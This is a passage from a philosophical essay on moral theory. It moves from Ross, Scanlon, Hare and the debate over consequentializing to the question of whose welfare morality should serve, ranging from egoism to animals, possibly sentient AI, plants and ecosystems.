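Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, turned this outlook into a theory with several basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return favors, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring people. He called these duties "prima facie", meaning that each one counts in favor of an act and settles what to do unless something weightier opposes it. Promoting the general good is one duty among several, and Ross does not derive the duty to keep agreements from a single final goal. The duty to obey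 the law, which Socrates discussed in the *Crito*, rests in Ross's view partly on gratitude, partly on an implicit promise and partly on the good that laws do.

Ross's best-known argument concerns a promise. Suppose keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other effects equal. If the only duty were to produce the most good, the promiser would have to break the promise. He thought hardly anyone would accept this on reflection. A much larger difference could justify breaking it, as when someone misses a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident.

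Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking it weakens that trust. If keeping the promise adds 30 units of good in this way and breaking it destroys 20, keeping it is better, by 1,030 to 981. But Ross pointed out that we can always suppose that breaking the promise does enough immediate good to make up the difference. If it does 1,051 units, the total after the loss of trust is 1,031, and the utilitarian must again recommend breaking the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross also imagined two men dying together, alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. He thought the promise still binds, even though nobody else's trust is at stake.

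These cases count against the view that each act should produce the most good. They count less against Rawls's early proposal, in which the general welfare justifies the practice of promising and the rules of that practice determine what the promiser should do. A utilitarian who accepts this proposal can agree with Ross about the 1,001 units but would still disagree with him about why the promise binds. Ross held that a promise puts the promiser in a new relation to a particular person, and that this relation creates a duty regardless of how useful the practice is.

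Critics complained that Ross gave no rule for deciding between conflicting duties. He admitted this, but said that people who want to produce the most good have the same difficulty when they must choose between, say, knowledge and pleasure. He also could not prove that promises are binding. He regarded this as self-evident and could only ask anyone who disagreed to think again.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. For example, people who receive promises could reasonably reject a principle that lets others break a promise whenever this would do slightly more good, because they could no longer count on what they had been told. The person who would have gained the small extra benefit has a much weaker complaint against a principle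 that forbids breaking the promise.

Scanlon does not add up small complaints to outweigh a large one. In his example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment compares with Jones's pain. Welfare gives people reasons to reject principles, but no total of welfare is the goal. Scanlon says that people who act on such principles stand in a valuable relation of mutual recognition. This relation is not a goal either, because people stand in it by treating others justifiably. A woman could not achieve it by betraying one neighbor so that two others would treat each other better.

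### Hare's formal definition

R. M. Hare thought that philosophers could say what moral judgments are without saying what they are about. LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that Hare's early work attributed two features to these judgments. A moral judgment is prescriptive, because sincerely accepting that one ought to do something means accepting an instruction to do it. It is also universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes it must make the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, including cases where the roles are reversed.

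Hare's example is a creditor who wants to imprison his debtor, as the law allows. The creditor himself owes money to a third man.

1. The creditor considers the judgment "I ought to have my debtor imprisoned."
2. Because the judgment is universalizable, it commits him to saying that anyone in his position ought to do the same, so the third man ought to have him imprisoned.
3. Because it is prescriptive, it commits him to the instruction "Let me be imprisoned."
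4. He cannot sincerely accept that instruction, so he must give up the original judgment.

The creditor only has to say what he now prescribes for an imagined case in which he is the debtor. So it makes no difference if the third man is kind and would never send him to prison, or even if there is no third man.

This argument draws on logic, the facts and the creditor's own wishes. Hare accepted that no moral principle with any content follows from the two formal features alone. The creditor can also avoid the argument's conclusion by making no moral judgment. If he is what Hare called a fanatic, he can avoid it by agreeing that he should go to prison too. The definition therefore leaves open what a code aims at, and whether it aims at anything.

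A definition this open allows some odd moral codes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems possible for someone to grow up believing that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. The philosopher Philippa Foot objected in the late 1950s that there must be some limit, and compared moral approval with pride. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, people can be proud only of something they regard as their own achievement or advantage. It makes no sense for a man to be proud of laying one hand over the other three times in an hour without some special background, such as recovery from a stroke. Foot thought that clasping one's hands three times an hour likewise could not be a good action without a background that connected it with human good or harm.

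In a 1963 lecture called *Descriptivism*, Hare replied that a man who praised people for clasping their hands would be astonishing but not unintelligible. Listeners might at first wonder whether they had understood him. They would be surprised because human beings do not care about such things, not because calling them "good" would be a misuse of the word.

The case of the shorts does not settle this dispute. Most people would understand the belief, but perhaps only because they would assume it concerned modesty or respect. If the man denied any such connection, Foot could say that he was calling a strange aversion a moral belief. Hare could answer that holding a moral belief means applying a rule to everyone, oneself included, and feeling bound by it, as the man does. Even if Foot is right, her limit does not require morality to have a single final goal. Ross's seven duties all have some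 connection with human good or harm, yet he denied that they serve one end.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected that Hare's definition is too narrow. He used Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a French student who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student might decide what he ought to do but refuse to prescribe the same choice to anyone else in his position. A pacifist might likewise say that he ought not to fight, but that he cannot condemn people who do. MacIntyre thought that Hare had taken the liberal demand to judge everyone by the same standard and made it part of the meaning of "moral." Don Locke answered that the student can judge that another man in the same situation acts wrongly without blaming him for it. But Locke also thought that Hare's requirement was nearly trivial, because it only commits people to judging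 cases alike unless the cases differ.

### Giving any code a goal

Philosophers have a simple way to give a goal to a code that seems to have none. For example, a code might forbid breaking promises under any circumstances. For every choice a person could face, philosophers can assign a value of 1 to each act the code permits and 0 to each act it forbids, then define the code's goal as producing as much value as possible. Keeping a promise has a value of 1 and breaking it has a value of 0, so the rule "do whatever has the most value" gives the same verdicts as the original code. This is called "consequentializing" because it turns a theory into a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. If the code ranks some permitted acts above others, the higher-ranked acts can be given higher values.

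A goal that gives an act a value of 0 because the code forbids it cannot justify anything. If a villager asks why he may not break his promise, the answer is that breaking it has a value of 0, and if he asks why it has that value, the answer is that the code forbids it. People who think shorts are immoral and people who think they are compulsory could each produce a goal in this way.

Utilitarianism can also be translated into Kantian terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* points out that one could "Kantianize" it by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. The resulting theory uses Kant's vocabulary but reaches the same verdicts as Bentham's. If translating Kant's theory into the language of goals proved that his followers were really pursuing one, this translation would prove that utilitarians were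 really Kantians.

Rawls's definition of a teleological theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) rules out the trick. In such a theory, the good is defined independently of the right, and the right is then whatever produces the most good. The utilitarian's goal passes this test because people can tell what pleasure is before they know which acts are right, but the values of 1 and 0 fail it. Rawls thought the test also excludes a theory that counts a fair distribution of goods as one of the goods to be produced, because that theory uses an idea of what is right to define what is good.

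Some philosophers translate theories for a more serious reason. They are drawn to the idea that people may always bring about the outcome they ought to prefer, but they want a version of it that doesn't permit killing the innocent. They therefore judge separately which outcomes a person ought to prefer and which acts are right, and revise each set of judgments in the light of the other. These judgments can conflict. A mother might think that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. To base right action on what she ought to prefer, she has to give up one of these beliefs. A goal that can conflict with a code's verdicts in this way provides information that the verdicts alone do not.

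### My promises and everyone's promises

Many codes give people what philosophers call agent-relative aims, which refer to the person who has them. Everyone can share the aim "that promises be kept", but "that I keep my promises" is a different aim for each person. Acting on either aim usually means doing the same thing, because people can do more to keep their own promises than to get others to keep theirs.

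Suppose, however, that a villager named Ana has promised to mend an old man's roof on Saturday. Five of her neighbors have each made a similar promise to someone else, but they will go to a fair instead unless Ana spends the day talking them out of it. If her aim is for as many promises as possible to be kept, she should talk to her neighbors, but if it is to keep her own promises, she should mend the roof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that common sense favors keeping one's own promise in such cases. Many people are even surer that a bystander should refuse to kill a stranger when a gang threatens to kill five others unless the bystander does.

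Counting a broken promise as a consequence that is bad in itself would help with Ross's 1,001 units, because the badness of the breach could outweigh the extra unit. But it would not help with Ana's case. There, five promises are broken if she keeps hers and only one if she breaks it, so the more heavily breaches count, the stronger the case for breaking her promise.

Defenders of the translation usually respond by giving each person their own ranking of outcomes. Ana should rank the outcome in which she keeps her promise above the one in which the other five keep theirs, because she has a special responsibility for what she does. A visitor to the village has no such reason to rank them that way. James Dreier gives a familiar example of this kind of preference, observing that it is fitting for a parent to care more about their own children's safety than about the safety of another parent's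 children, and for that other parent to do the reverse.

Critics say this explanation is backward. Ross and E. F. Carritt both held that if people think a broken promise is bad, it is because they already think breaking it is wrong. Christopher Howard similarly objects that the bystander's reason not to kill the sixth stranger has to do with the stranger, not with a self-indulgent wish to keep their own hands clean. Defenders can reply that the bystander ought to have this preference because the stranger is owed respect. But then the explanation rests mostly on respect, an idea Kant's followers already had.

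### Which theories resist

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argued that some theories cannot be translated, provided that "maximize the good" means something definite. He let the translator define "the good" as the one thing that people ought to maximize, but there may be no such thing. He compared the term with "phlogiston," the name that eighteenth-century chemists gave to a substance they thought burning released. Defining the term did not make phlogiston theory true, because burning releases no such substance.

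Brown required a single ranking of complete outcomes from better to worse that stays the same whoever is choosing and whatever the alternatives are. On this ranking, an act is right if and only if no available outcome is better than its own. He proved that a theory fits such a ranking only if it meets three conditions, each of which excludes some familiar views.

The first condition is that people who face the same set of outcomes ought to choose the same ones. Theories with agent-relative aims break it. Brown considered the reply that everyone might share the aim of doing what is best relative to themselves, as two runners share the aim of winning. But the theory's verdicts do not determine how an outcome ranked from one runner's position compares with an outcome ranked from the other's. Many rankings would fit the verdicts equally well, so no single one could be "the good."

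The second condition is that every choice includes at least one permissible act. Suppose a code absolutely forbids breaking promises, and a man has made two promises but can keep only one. Under this code, everything he can do is wrong. But any ranking of his options puts at least one option at the top. The values of 1 and 0 fail here as well, because both options get 0, which is then the highest value available, so the translated theory permits both.

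The third condition is that if one outcome is permissible and another is not, the second can never be permissible while the first is available. Brown gives an example of a theory that breaks this condition: it permits any outcome with at least 80 percent of the total welfare of the best one available.

| Outcome | Total welfare | When the choice is among A, B and C | When the choice is among A, B and D |
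|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Permitted | Permitted |
| B | 80 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| C | 120 | Permitted | Not available |
| D | 60 | Not available | Forbidden |

In the first choice, A is permitted and B is not, so A must rank above B. In the second, both are permitted, so they must rank equally. No fixed ranking can place A both above B and equal to it.

Other philosophers still think that every plausible theory has a translation. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Martin Peterson and Douglas Portmore among them. Dreier regards theories that leave people with no permissible option as implausible, so he accepts that they have no translation. Peterson would allow circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option has another above it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what kinds of ranking can count as a goal. A village could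 work together toward a goal that meets Brown's conditions, but it is harder to see how it could do so if the goal changed with each villager and each set of options.

Brown thought his result was good news for consequentialists, because it showed that their view has content that others can deny. He also concluded that their opponents need not make the perverse-sounding claim that people should sometimes do less good than they could. They can instead deny that there is any such thing as "the good," in the sense of one thing that everyone ought to maximize.

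Foot had reached a related conclusion in 1985 by a different argument. She thought that consequentialism troubles even those who reject it because it seems obvious that nobody should prefer a worse outcome when a better one is possible. She answered that people have no idea of "the best state of affairs" that is independent of morality and could be used to judge it. Within morality, the phrase means roughly the outcome that a benevolent person would favor among those that justice permits. The philosopher Voorhoeve describes this as returning the phrase to its everyday use. If Foot is right, nobody can argue for killing one person to save five by pointing out that the result would be better, because only results that justice permits are candidates for the best.

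An obvious objection is that people do compare states of affairs without thinking about anyone's duties. An earthquake that kills five is better than one that kills ten. Foot could accept this, since a benevolent person would hope for fewer deaths. She doubts that such comparisons have authority when benevolence and justice conflict, and the earthquake case does not show that they do. But a utilitarian who defines the best outcome as the one with the most pleasure has given "best outcome" a clear meaning without mentioning justice, and Foot would need a separate argument that pleasure is the wrong measure.

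### Mistakes in a code without a goal

If Kant, Prichard and Ross are right, some moral codes have no final goal except the trivial kind that anyone can infer from their verdicts. Nobody can then say that such a code aims at the wrong thing, but its basic principle can still be mistaken, which is an error at the same level as a wrong goal.

The founding families who wanted to bar newcomers from the lake argued that the village should do whatever was best for them. They could have argued without any goal:

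1. The families who settled a lake first have the right to decide who fishes there.
2. The founding families settled this lake first and have decided against the newcomers.
3. Therefore, the newcomers have no right to fish there.

This argument is as valid as the original. A newcomer who accepts the history can reject the conclusion only by denying the first premise. Showing that the rule makes people poorer is not enough to refute that premise, because it does not claim that the rule benefits anyone. The newcomer might instead say that arriving first gives nobody such a right, or, following Scanlon, that latecomers could reasonably reject the principle.

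A code can also leave out a principle it should contain. Someone who accepted all of Ross's duties except the duty to make up for past wrongs could apply the rest faultlessly and still treat people badly. Or a code can have the right principles but apply them to too few people. A slaveholder who prided himself on keeping his word might have thought that a promise to an enslaved man did not count. He was mistaken about who can have a claim on him, not about what promises are for.

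## Whose welfare morality should serve

A slaveholder who thinks a promise to an enslaved man does not count has left out someone his code should protect. Philosophers disagree about whose welfare a moral code should serve. Egoists think it should serve only the person who lives by it. Others think it should serve a society, all of humanity, every creature that can feel, or everything alive.

### Moral agents and moral patients

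A moral code can bind only moral agents, who can understand rules and act on them. Moral patients are beings who deserve consideration because they "matter for their own sakes" (UTS, *Should we widen our moral circle?*, 2025). Most adults are both, while a newborn is only a patient.

Beings that can't recognize a moral claim can still be wronged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*. The entry is responding to some people's argument that only humans count because only humans can recognize moral claims. A heron can't keep a promise, but this doesn't show that people may do what they like to it. Excluding the heron requires a further premise, such as that morality is a bargain that protects only those who can keep it.

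Knowing who counts also leaves open how much they count. The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster (1978) called the first question moral considerability and the second moral significance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an animal has moral status if its suffering is at least somewhat bad for the animal's own sake. Some philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees above this low bar. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Considerability* (2022) points out that knowing that animals deserve consideration is not enough to tell whether eating meat is wrong. One would also need to know whether animals have rights, or how to weigh their interests against other interests.

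### The individual

Egoism, as a view of morality's goal, holds that a person's moral code should serve that person's own welfare. It is not the claim that people always act selfishly, because if they did, there would be no point in recommending egoism.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes showed in *Leviathan* (1651) how much of ordinary morality an egoist could accept. He argued that without a common power to restrain them, people would compete for the same things, distrust one another and attack first for safety. Weaker people could kill even the strongest by stealth or by joining forces. Each person therefore has reason to seek peace, to give up some freedom if others will do the same, and to keep agreements. These rules protect everyone, but each person's reason for following them is to stay alive.

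Hobbes imagined a "Fool" who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes answered that nobody can count on cheating unnoticed, and that a known cheat can keep his place in society only through other people's mistakes. This is good advice for most people most of the time, but it is less convincing for someone almost certain to get away with cheating or too powerful to need allies. The argument also gives little protection to those who have nothing to bargain with. These include animals, with whom Hobbes thought covenants impossible, and may include a sick widow whom a strong fishing family has no reason to fear.

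In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick based a case for egoism on the separateness of individuals rather than on fear. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental, so each person is concerned with their own life in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. A rational egoist considers the whole of that life and will give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. Sidgwick saw that a critic could then ask why it should matter who has a pleasure if it doesn't matter when it comes. The egoist can answer that he will still be the same person next year, whereas his neighbor is always someone else. Sidgwick could not refute this answer, though he also believed in aiming at everyone's good. G. E. Moore and others tried to prove that egoism contradicts itself, but even if it is consistent, it may serve too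 few people.

The Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand (1961), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, tried to derive egoism from the nature of life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* reports, only a few professional philosophers have taken her work seriously. But she defended the view more openly than almost anyone else, and her argument is explicit enough to examine:

1. To value something is to act to gain or keep it, so there must be someone for whom it is valuable, and something must be at stake.
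2. Only living things have something at stake, because only they can cease to exist by failing to act. An indestructible robot could gain or lose nothing, so it could have no values.
3. An organism's own life is therefore its ultimate value, and whatever furthers that life is good for it.
4. Human beings survive by reason, but nothing makes them use it automatically, so they need a code to guide them.
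5. Each person's code should therefore serve that person's own life and happiness.

The last step is the weakest. A gardener can agree that water is good for a rose without thinking that anyone ought to water it. Similarly, even if certain things are good for me, it does not follow that I should pursue only those things. Many people also value some things more than staying alive. Rand replied that she meant the kind of life proper to a rational being, not bare physical survival. That ideal is more attractive, but the second and third steps do not support it, because they concern only the difference between existing and not existing.

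Rand also denied that egoism would set people against one another. She held that the rational interests of people who do not desire "the unearned" never clash, because such people deal with one another as traders. Suppose two families want a mooring that only one can have. Rand could reply that the losing family has no rational interest in something it did not earn, but then she needs a rule for what counts as earning a mooring. That rule has to come from something other than the two families' interests, because those conflict.

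In the Ayn Rand Institute's *Introduction to The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964), Rand complained that altruists judge acts only by who benefits, and so condemn both an industrialist and a bank robber for seeking their own wealth. Few altruists would accept this description, but she was right that we can know whom an act should benefit without knowing what is good for them.

Ayn Rand's "The Ethics of Emergencies" describes a husband who can spend his money on saving either his wife or ten women who mean nothing to him. Rand thinks he should save his wife, and that this is no sacrifice, because his happiness depends on her. Many people would agree that he should save her. But Rand says that what distinguishes the wife from the others is "nothing but her value to the husband," so if he stopped loving her, he would lose this reason to save her. On most other views, her life matters for her own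 sake, whether or not he loves her.

### Society

Charles Darwin thought that the earliest moral codes served the tribe rather than the individual or humanity. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, he wrote that people in early societies judged acts good or bad "solely as they obviously affect the welfare of the tribe." No tribe could hold together if its members often robbed and murdered one another, so people condemned these acts within the tribe, but they might honor a man for robbing strangers. They admired courage because the tribe needed it, and did not condemn drunkenness because its harm to others was less obvious.

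Darwin relied on reports by travelers and colonial officials, and he shared many of their prejudices about the peoples he called "savages." Some of his own examples are also hard to reconcile with his claim. One is an Australian man who grew thin and restless because he had not killed a woman from a distant tribe, a duty he believed he owed his dead wife. It is unclear how this killing would have helped the man's tribe. Darwin attributed harmful customs to ignorance and poor reasoning about what benefits the community, but allowing for such mistakes makes his claim compatible with almost any custom.

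He also suggested that the standard of morality should be the "general good" of the community rather than its general happiness. He defined the general good as rearing as many individuals as possible in full vigor and health, with all their faculties perfect. He thought welfare and happiness usually coincide. They could differ, however, in a community that raised many healthy but miserable people.

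A society's welfare can mean that its members live well or that the group itself survives. If all the young people in a fishing village move to the city, each of them may have a better life, but in forty years the village will be gone. Someone who cares about the members should help them leave, while someone who cares about the village's survival has a reason to keep them there. A group can also survive by harming its members, as the village would if it lasted for centuries by working its poorest families to exhaustion.

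Darwin's theory of how morality evolved does not settle whose welfare morality should serve, though the two questions are easy to confuse. Hale explains in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Darwin appealed to the natural selection of groups rather than individuals. If tribes with more loyal members outlasted others, this would help explain why people feel loyalty, but it would not show that a tribe's survival is worth more than its members' lives.

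Rand thought any appeal to the good of society was dangerous. She argued that society is only a number of individuals, so in practice "the good of society" means whatever some of them declare it to be, and the rest must serve it. This is a serious objection to treating the group as a being with its own wishes. It is a weaker objection to the view that a code should serve all of a society's members, because anyone can examine their welfare.

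The American philosopher David Copp has developed a careful modern version of the social view. He explains in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* that the point of morality is to enable people in a society to get along, cope with shared difficulties, meet their needs and flourish. In his original theory, a code is justified for a society if it would be rational for the society to choose it over any other. In a simpler version, the justified code is the one whose general acceptance would most help the society meet its needs and further its nonmoral values.

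A society's opinions can still be wrong on this view. A code that permits birth control might suit a society's needs best even if nearly everyone there firmly rejects it. Copp also accepts that an act may be wrong relative to the code justified for one society but not relative to the code justified for another. He compares this with weight, which depends on the gravitational field an object is in. But he thinks all societies have the same basic needs, so those in similar circumstances should generally have similar codes.

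Copp links a group's survival to its members' welfare by arguing that a society cannot meet its own needs unless it enables its members to meet theirs. This is plausible for most members, but slave societies lasted for centuries while many people in them lived wretchedly, so a morality aimed at the group's survival may not protect everyone.

Outsiders are a harder problem, because a strong society might meet its needs very well by raiding a weak one. *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (Copp, 1997) replied that members of other societies, animals and even features of the environment might have moral status that does not derive from anyone else's. *Animals, Fundamental Moral Standing, and Speciesism* (Copp, 2012) argued that people can have duties directly to animals even though morality's fundamental concern is human welfare. These claims are compatible if what justifies a code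 can differ from what its rules protect. The village might get along best if everyone learned to be gentle with animals for the animals' own sake. But the animals' protection would then depend on whether such a rule suited the village, and so would protection for the people across the lake.

### Humanity

Under Hobbes's argument, the village has no obligation to care about distant people who can neither help nor harm it. Under Copp's, it has one only if caring about them meets the village's own needs. Darwin thought that once people sympathized with fellow citizens they had never met, only "an artificial barrier" kept them from sympathizing with people of all nations. He may be right about how sympathy spreads, but that does not show that it ought to spread.

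Another kind of argument starts from why hunger is bad for a villager. It weakens him, hurts him and shortens his life, and it does the same to a stranger, wherever he lives. Anyone who counts the villager's hunger as bad for these reasons has the same reasons to count the stranger's. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the point in 1972 with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. He argued that a passerby ought to wade in even if it ruins his clothes, and that distance makes no moral difference when people can save a child abroad at a similar cost.

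Critics of impartial concern object that people have special duties to their families and friends. A mother who spent as much effort on every child in the world as on her own would probably be a bad mother. Defenders usually reply that an impartial goal can support partial rules. Children do better if each has a devoted parent, so a code that counts all children equally should encourage that devotion. This reply relies on Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. It does not satisfy those who think the mother's duty comes from her relationship with her child rather than from the good that such relationships do. They can agree that every child counts but deny that every child has an equal claim on her.

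The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for human beings as such. Many philosophers call this speciesism, a word Richard Ryder coined in the 1970s to suggest a likeness to racism. In a description of his lecture "The Human Prejudice" on the University of Oregon's website, Williams said that these critics suffer from a deep misconception and project human attitudes onto the universe.

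*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) sets out Williams's argument that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, are important. Human beings simply matter more to human beings. Critics want a better reason than species and usually offer a capacity such as rationality or the ability to feel. On Williams's view, if those capacities matter because people value them, people also value humanity. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, the critic is assuming the cosmic point of view that Williams rejects.

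Williams also described aliens who are wiser and kinder than humans and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He suspected that his critics might have to collaborate with them. In his view, someone who resisted would be acting from loyalty to the species, much as members of a cultural group might resist others who want to absorb them. The example shows that loyalty to humanity is understandable, but people could resist without it, by objecting that killing creatures who want to go on living is wrong, whatever their species. A utilitarian would find it harder to make this objection if the aliens' calculations were correct.

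Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could defend racism in the same way, by treating "he is one of us" as a reason that needs no support. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice. Racists have typically offered bad justifications, such as false claims about intelligence, while most people treat "it's a human being" as a reason in its own right. But this difference does not explain why a racist who gave up the false claims and appealed only to loyalty would be wrong. Williams admitted that, despite the difference, the preference for humans might still be a prejudice.

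McMahan, a former doctoral student of Williams, questions in his memoir *Bernard Williams* how much the preference for humans could justify even if it is legitimate. He argues that special ties greatly strengthen our reasons to help someone but add little to our reasons not to harm them. A father has much more reason to save his own child than to save a stranger, but his reason not to kill a stranger is almost as strong as his reason not to kill his child. McMahan also thinks that shared species is a very weak tie, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent. His first point severely limits Williams's argument. Loyalty might justify saving a person from a burning barn before a pig, but it would not justify raising the pig in misery.

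Williams thought people had reason to extend their sympathies to other animals. Grau, who defends him, finds the arguments against factory farming completely convincing. Their position therefore gives humans extra moral weight but still gives animals some.

### All creatures that can feel

If a stranger's welfare matters because hunger hurts them, the welfare of animals that feel hunger seems to matter too. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew this conclusion in 1789. He argued that moral concern should depend on the capacity to suffer rather than on reason or speech, noting that a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. He compared the treatment of animals with that of enslaved people, whom the law also left unprotected because of a difference that should not have mattered. Yet he saw nothing wrong with killing animals for food, because he thought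 they did not dread death and might die less painfully at human hands than in the wild.

Singer gave the argument its best-known form in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Because people differ in intelligence and ability, human equality has to be a principle about how to treat them, and it requires giving the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. A slow man's toothache matters as much as a clever man's, and if low intelligence does not make a human's pain less important, it cannot make a pig's pain less important either. Lacking language or reason cannot justify giving animals' interests less weight, because some humans, including infants and people with severe brain damage, lack them too.

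Equal consideration can still mean different treatment, because interests differ. A slap that would hurt a baby may barely trouble a horse, and a pig would gain nothing from the right to vote. Singer also thinks killing a person who has plans for the future is usually worse than killing an animal that has none.

Leslie Pickering Francis and Norman, in *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others*, dispute the step from human equality to equality for all animals. They argue that human beings can communicate with one another and share families, economies and political institutions, and that these relations justify giving human interests greater weight. But a baby abandoned at birth has few of these relations and surely still counts fully. Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, objects instead that sentience, or the capacity to feel, is too undifferentiated an idea to give all sentient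 animals equal standing. Both objections concern how much animals count, and neither gives a reason to ignore an animal's pain altogether. To that extent, the argument from hunger is very hard to resist.

In *The Moral Circle*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2025) asks what people owe to beings that may be able to feel. In a thought experiment that WellBeing International describes, the reader shares an apartment with two roommates who look and behave like ordinary humans, but one turns out to be a Neanderthal and the other a robot with a brain of silicon chips. Most people would probably treat the Neanderthal as before, which suggests that species matters less than they thought. The robot is more puzzling because being good company does not prove that it feels anything.

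Jeff Sebo and Robert Long hold that people have a duty to consider any being with a "non-negligible chance" of being conscious (quoted in *Artificial Persons*, 2026). WellBeing International reports that Sebo sets the threshold at roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance. That threshold would probably include many insects. Sebo concludes that vast numbers of beings deserve some consideration, "even if only a tiny amount" (quoted in Arts Alive SA's *"The Moral Circle" by Jeff Sebo*).

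Tiny amounts of moral weight can add up to outweigh human lives. Suppose the village could drain a marsh to prevent a fever that would kill ten people, but this would kill 100 million midges. Suppose each midge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to feel and, if it can, its life counts for a thousandth as much as a person's. Each midge then has an expected weight of one-millionth of a person. On these figures, the midges together count as much as 100 people, and the village should let the ten die. The figures are invented, apart from Sebo's threshold, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, treat the general problem as a real one for anyone who makes sentience central to moral standing.

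One reply is to give midges some consideration without adding up their claims, as Scanlon refuses to add up the disappointments of the television viewers. The village might then have to look for a less destructive way to prevent the fever, but it would not have to let people die if there was none. Another reply is to give each midge much less weight. Both replies accept that midges count, and both need a defense, because a weight chosen only to avoid an unwelcome result can't justify rejecting that result.

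### All living things

Singer thought moral concern should extend only to sentient beings. He wrote that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along a road, but a stone does not, because nothing that happens to a stone can affect its welfare. A reed is a harder case because it can be damaged.

Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and doctor, believed that people should revere everything alive. He wrote in the 1920s that each of us is life that wills to live among other life that wills to live. He knew that people must destroy some life to live, but thought they should never do it lightly. For instance, a farmer may mow a thousand flowers to feed his cows, but he should not idly knock the head off a roadside flower on his way home. But plants do not literally will anything, so a defender of Schweitzer's view needs some other account of how things can go well or badly for them.

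Goodpaster argued from the function of sentience. Animals evolved the capacity to feel pain because it helps them avoid threats to their lives, so he found it odd to value that capacity and not the life it protects. He concluded that being alive is the only nonarbitrary criterion for moral considerability. A critic can reply that something may matter for reasons unrelated to why it evolved. Love may have evolved because it helped people raise children, but love between people without children still has value. Goodpaster's conclusion is also less demanding than it sounds, because he left open how much a plant counts. It might count so little that nobody could take it into account in practice.

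In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor explained how a plant can have a good of its own. He called an organism a teleological center of life, meaning that its activities work together to keep it alive and help it develop and reproduce. Draining a marsh is bad for its reeds even though they feel nothing, and whether or not anyone wants them. One can learn what is good for reeds by studying them, much as a doctor learns what is good for an unconscious patient.

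Singer objected that a guided missile also adjusts its course toward an end, yet exploding is not good for the missile. Taylor answered that a machine's purposes come from the people who made it, while an organism's do not. This distinguishes a reed from a missile, but it doesn't explain why the origin of a purpose should matter so much if neither can experience anything.

Taylor thought that a duty to an organism required more than its having a good of its own. He added a set of beliefs about nature, including that humans are members of Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species and are not superior to them. He argued that people who accept this outlook will see all organisms as having equal inherent worth, a much stronger conclusion than Goodpaster's. To make it livable, Taylor added principles that allow people to defend themselves against dangerous organisms and to eat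 plants to survive. Critics think these principles bring back some of the human priority he had rejected.

Rand's view of plants was surprisingly close to Taylor's. She wrote that a plant's life is the standard of value directing its actions, and that only living things have anything to gain or lose. From this she concluded that each person should serve their own life, whereas Taylor concluded that people should respect every life. Their shared premise does not settle this disagreement, because it is about what is good for each organism and leaves open whose good anyone should promote.

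The argument from suffering does not require extending moral concern from animals to plants, because plants apparently cannot suffer. The argument from uncertainty is harder to limit to animals. *Artificial Persons* reports that Sebo accepts a low but non-negligible chance that beings without consciousness matter morally. If a small chance that an insect can feel is enough to include it, it is not obvious why a small chance that Taylor is right about plants is not enough to include a reed.

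### Ecosystems

The American forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold wanted ethics to cover "the land," meaning soils, waters, plants and animals together. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) he recalled that Odysseus, after returning from Troy, hanged a dozen slave girls whom he suspected of misbehavior. Odysseus had ideas of right and wrong, but he did not apply them to people he regarded as property. Leopold thought people still regarded the land as property in this sense. He argued that ethics arises among members of a community who depend on one another, and that ecology shows this community to include the land. In his view, an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community."

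Taylor's argument does not extend to ecosystems. The parts of a reed work together because reeds whose parts did so left more offspring, but a marsh does not have offspring. The philosopher Harley Cahen argued in 1988 that the apparent stability of an ecosystem is a by-product of what individual organisms do for themselves. If so, draining a marsh harms the things living in it but not the marsh itself. Leopold's appeal to community does not require an ecosystem to have goals. It is closer to Darwin's account of the tribe, and it raises the same question of whether morality should serve the welfare of the members or the survival of the whole.

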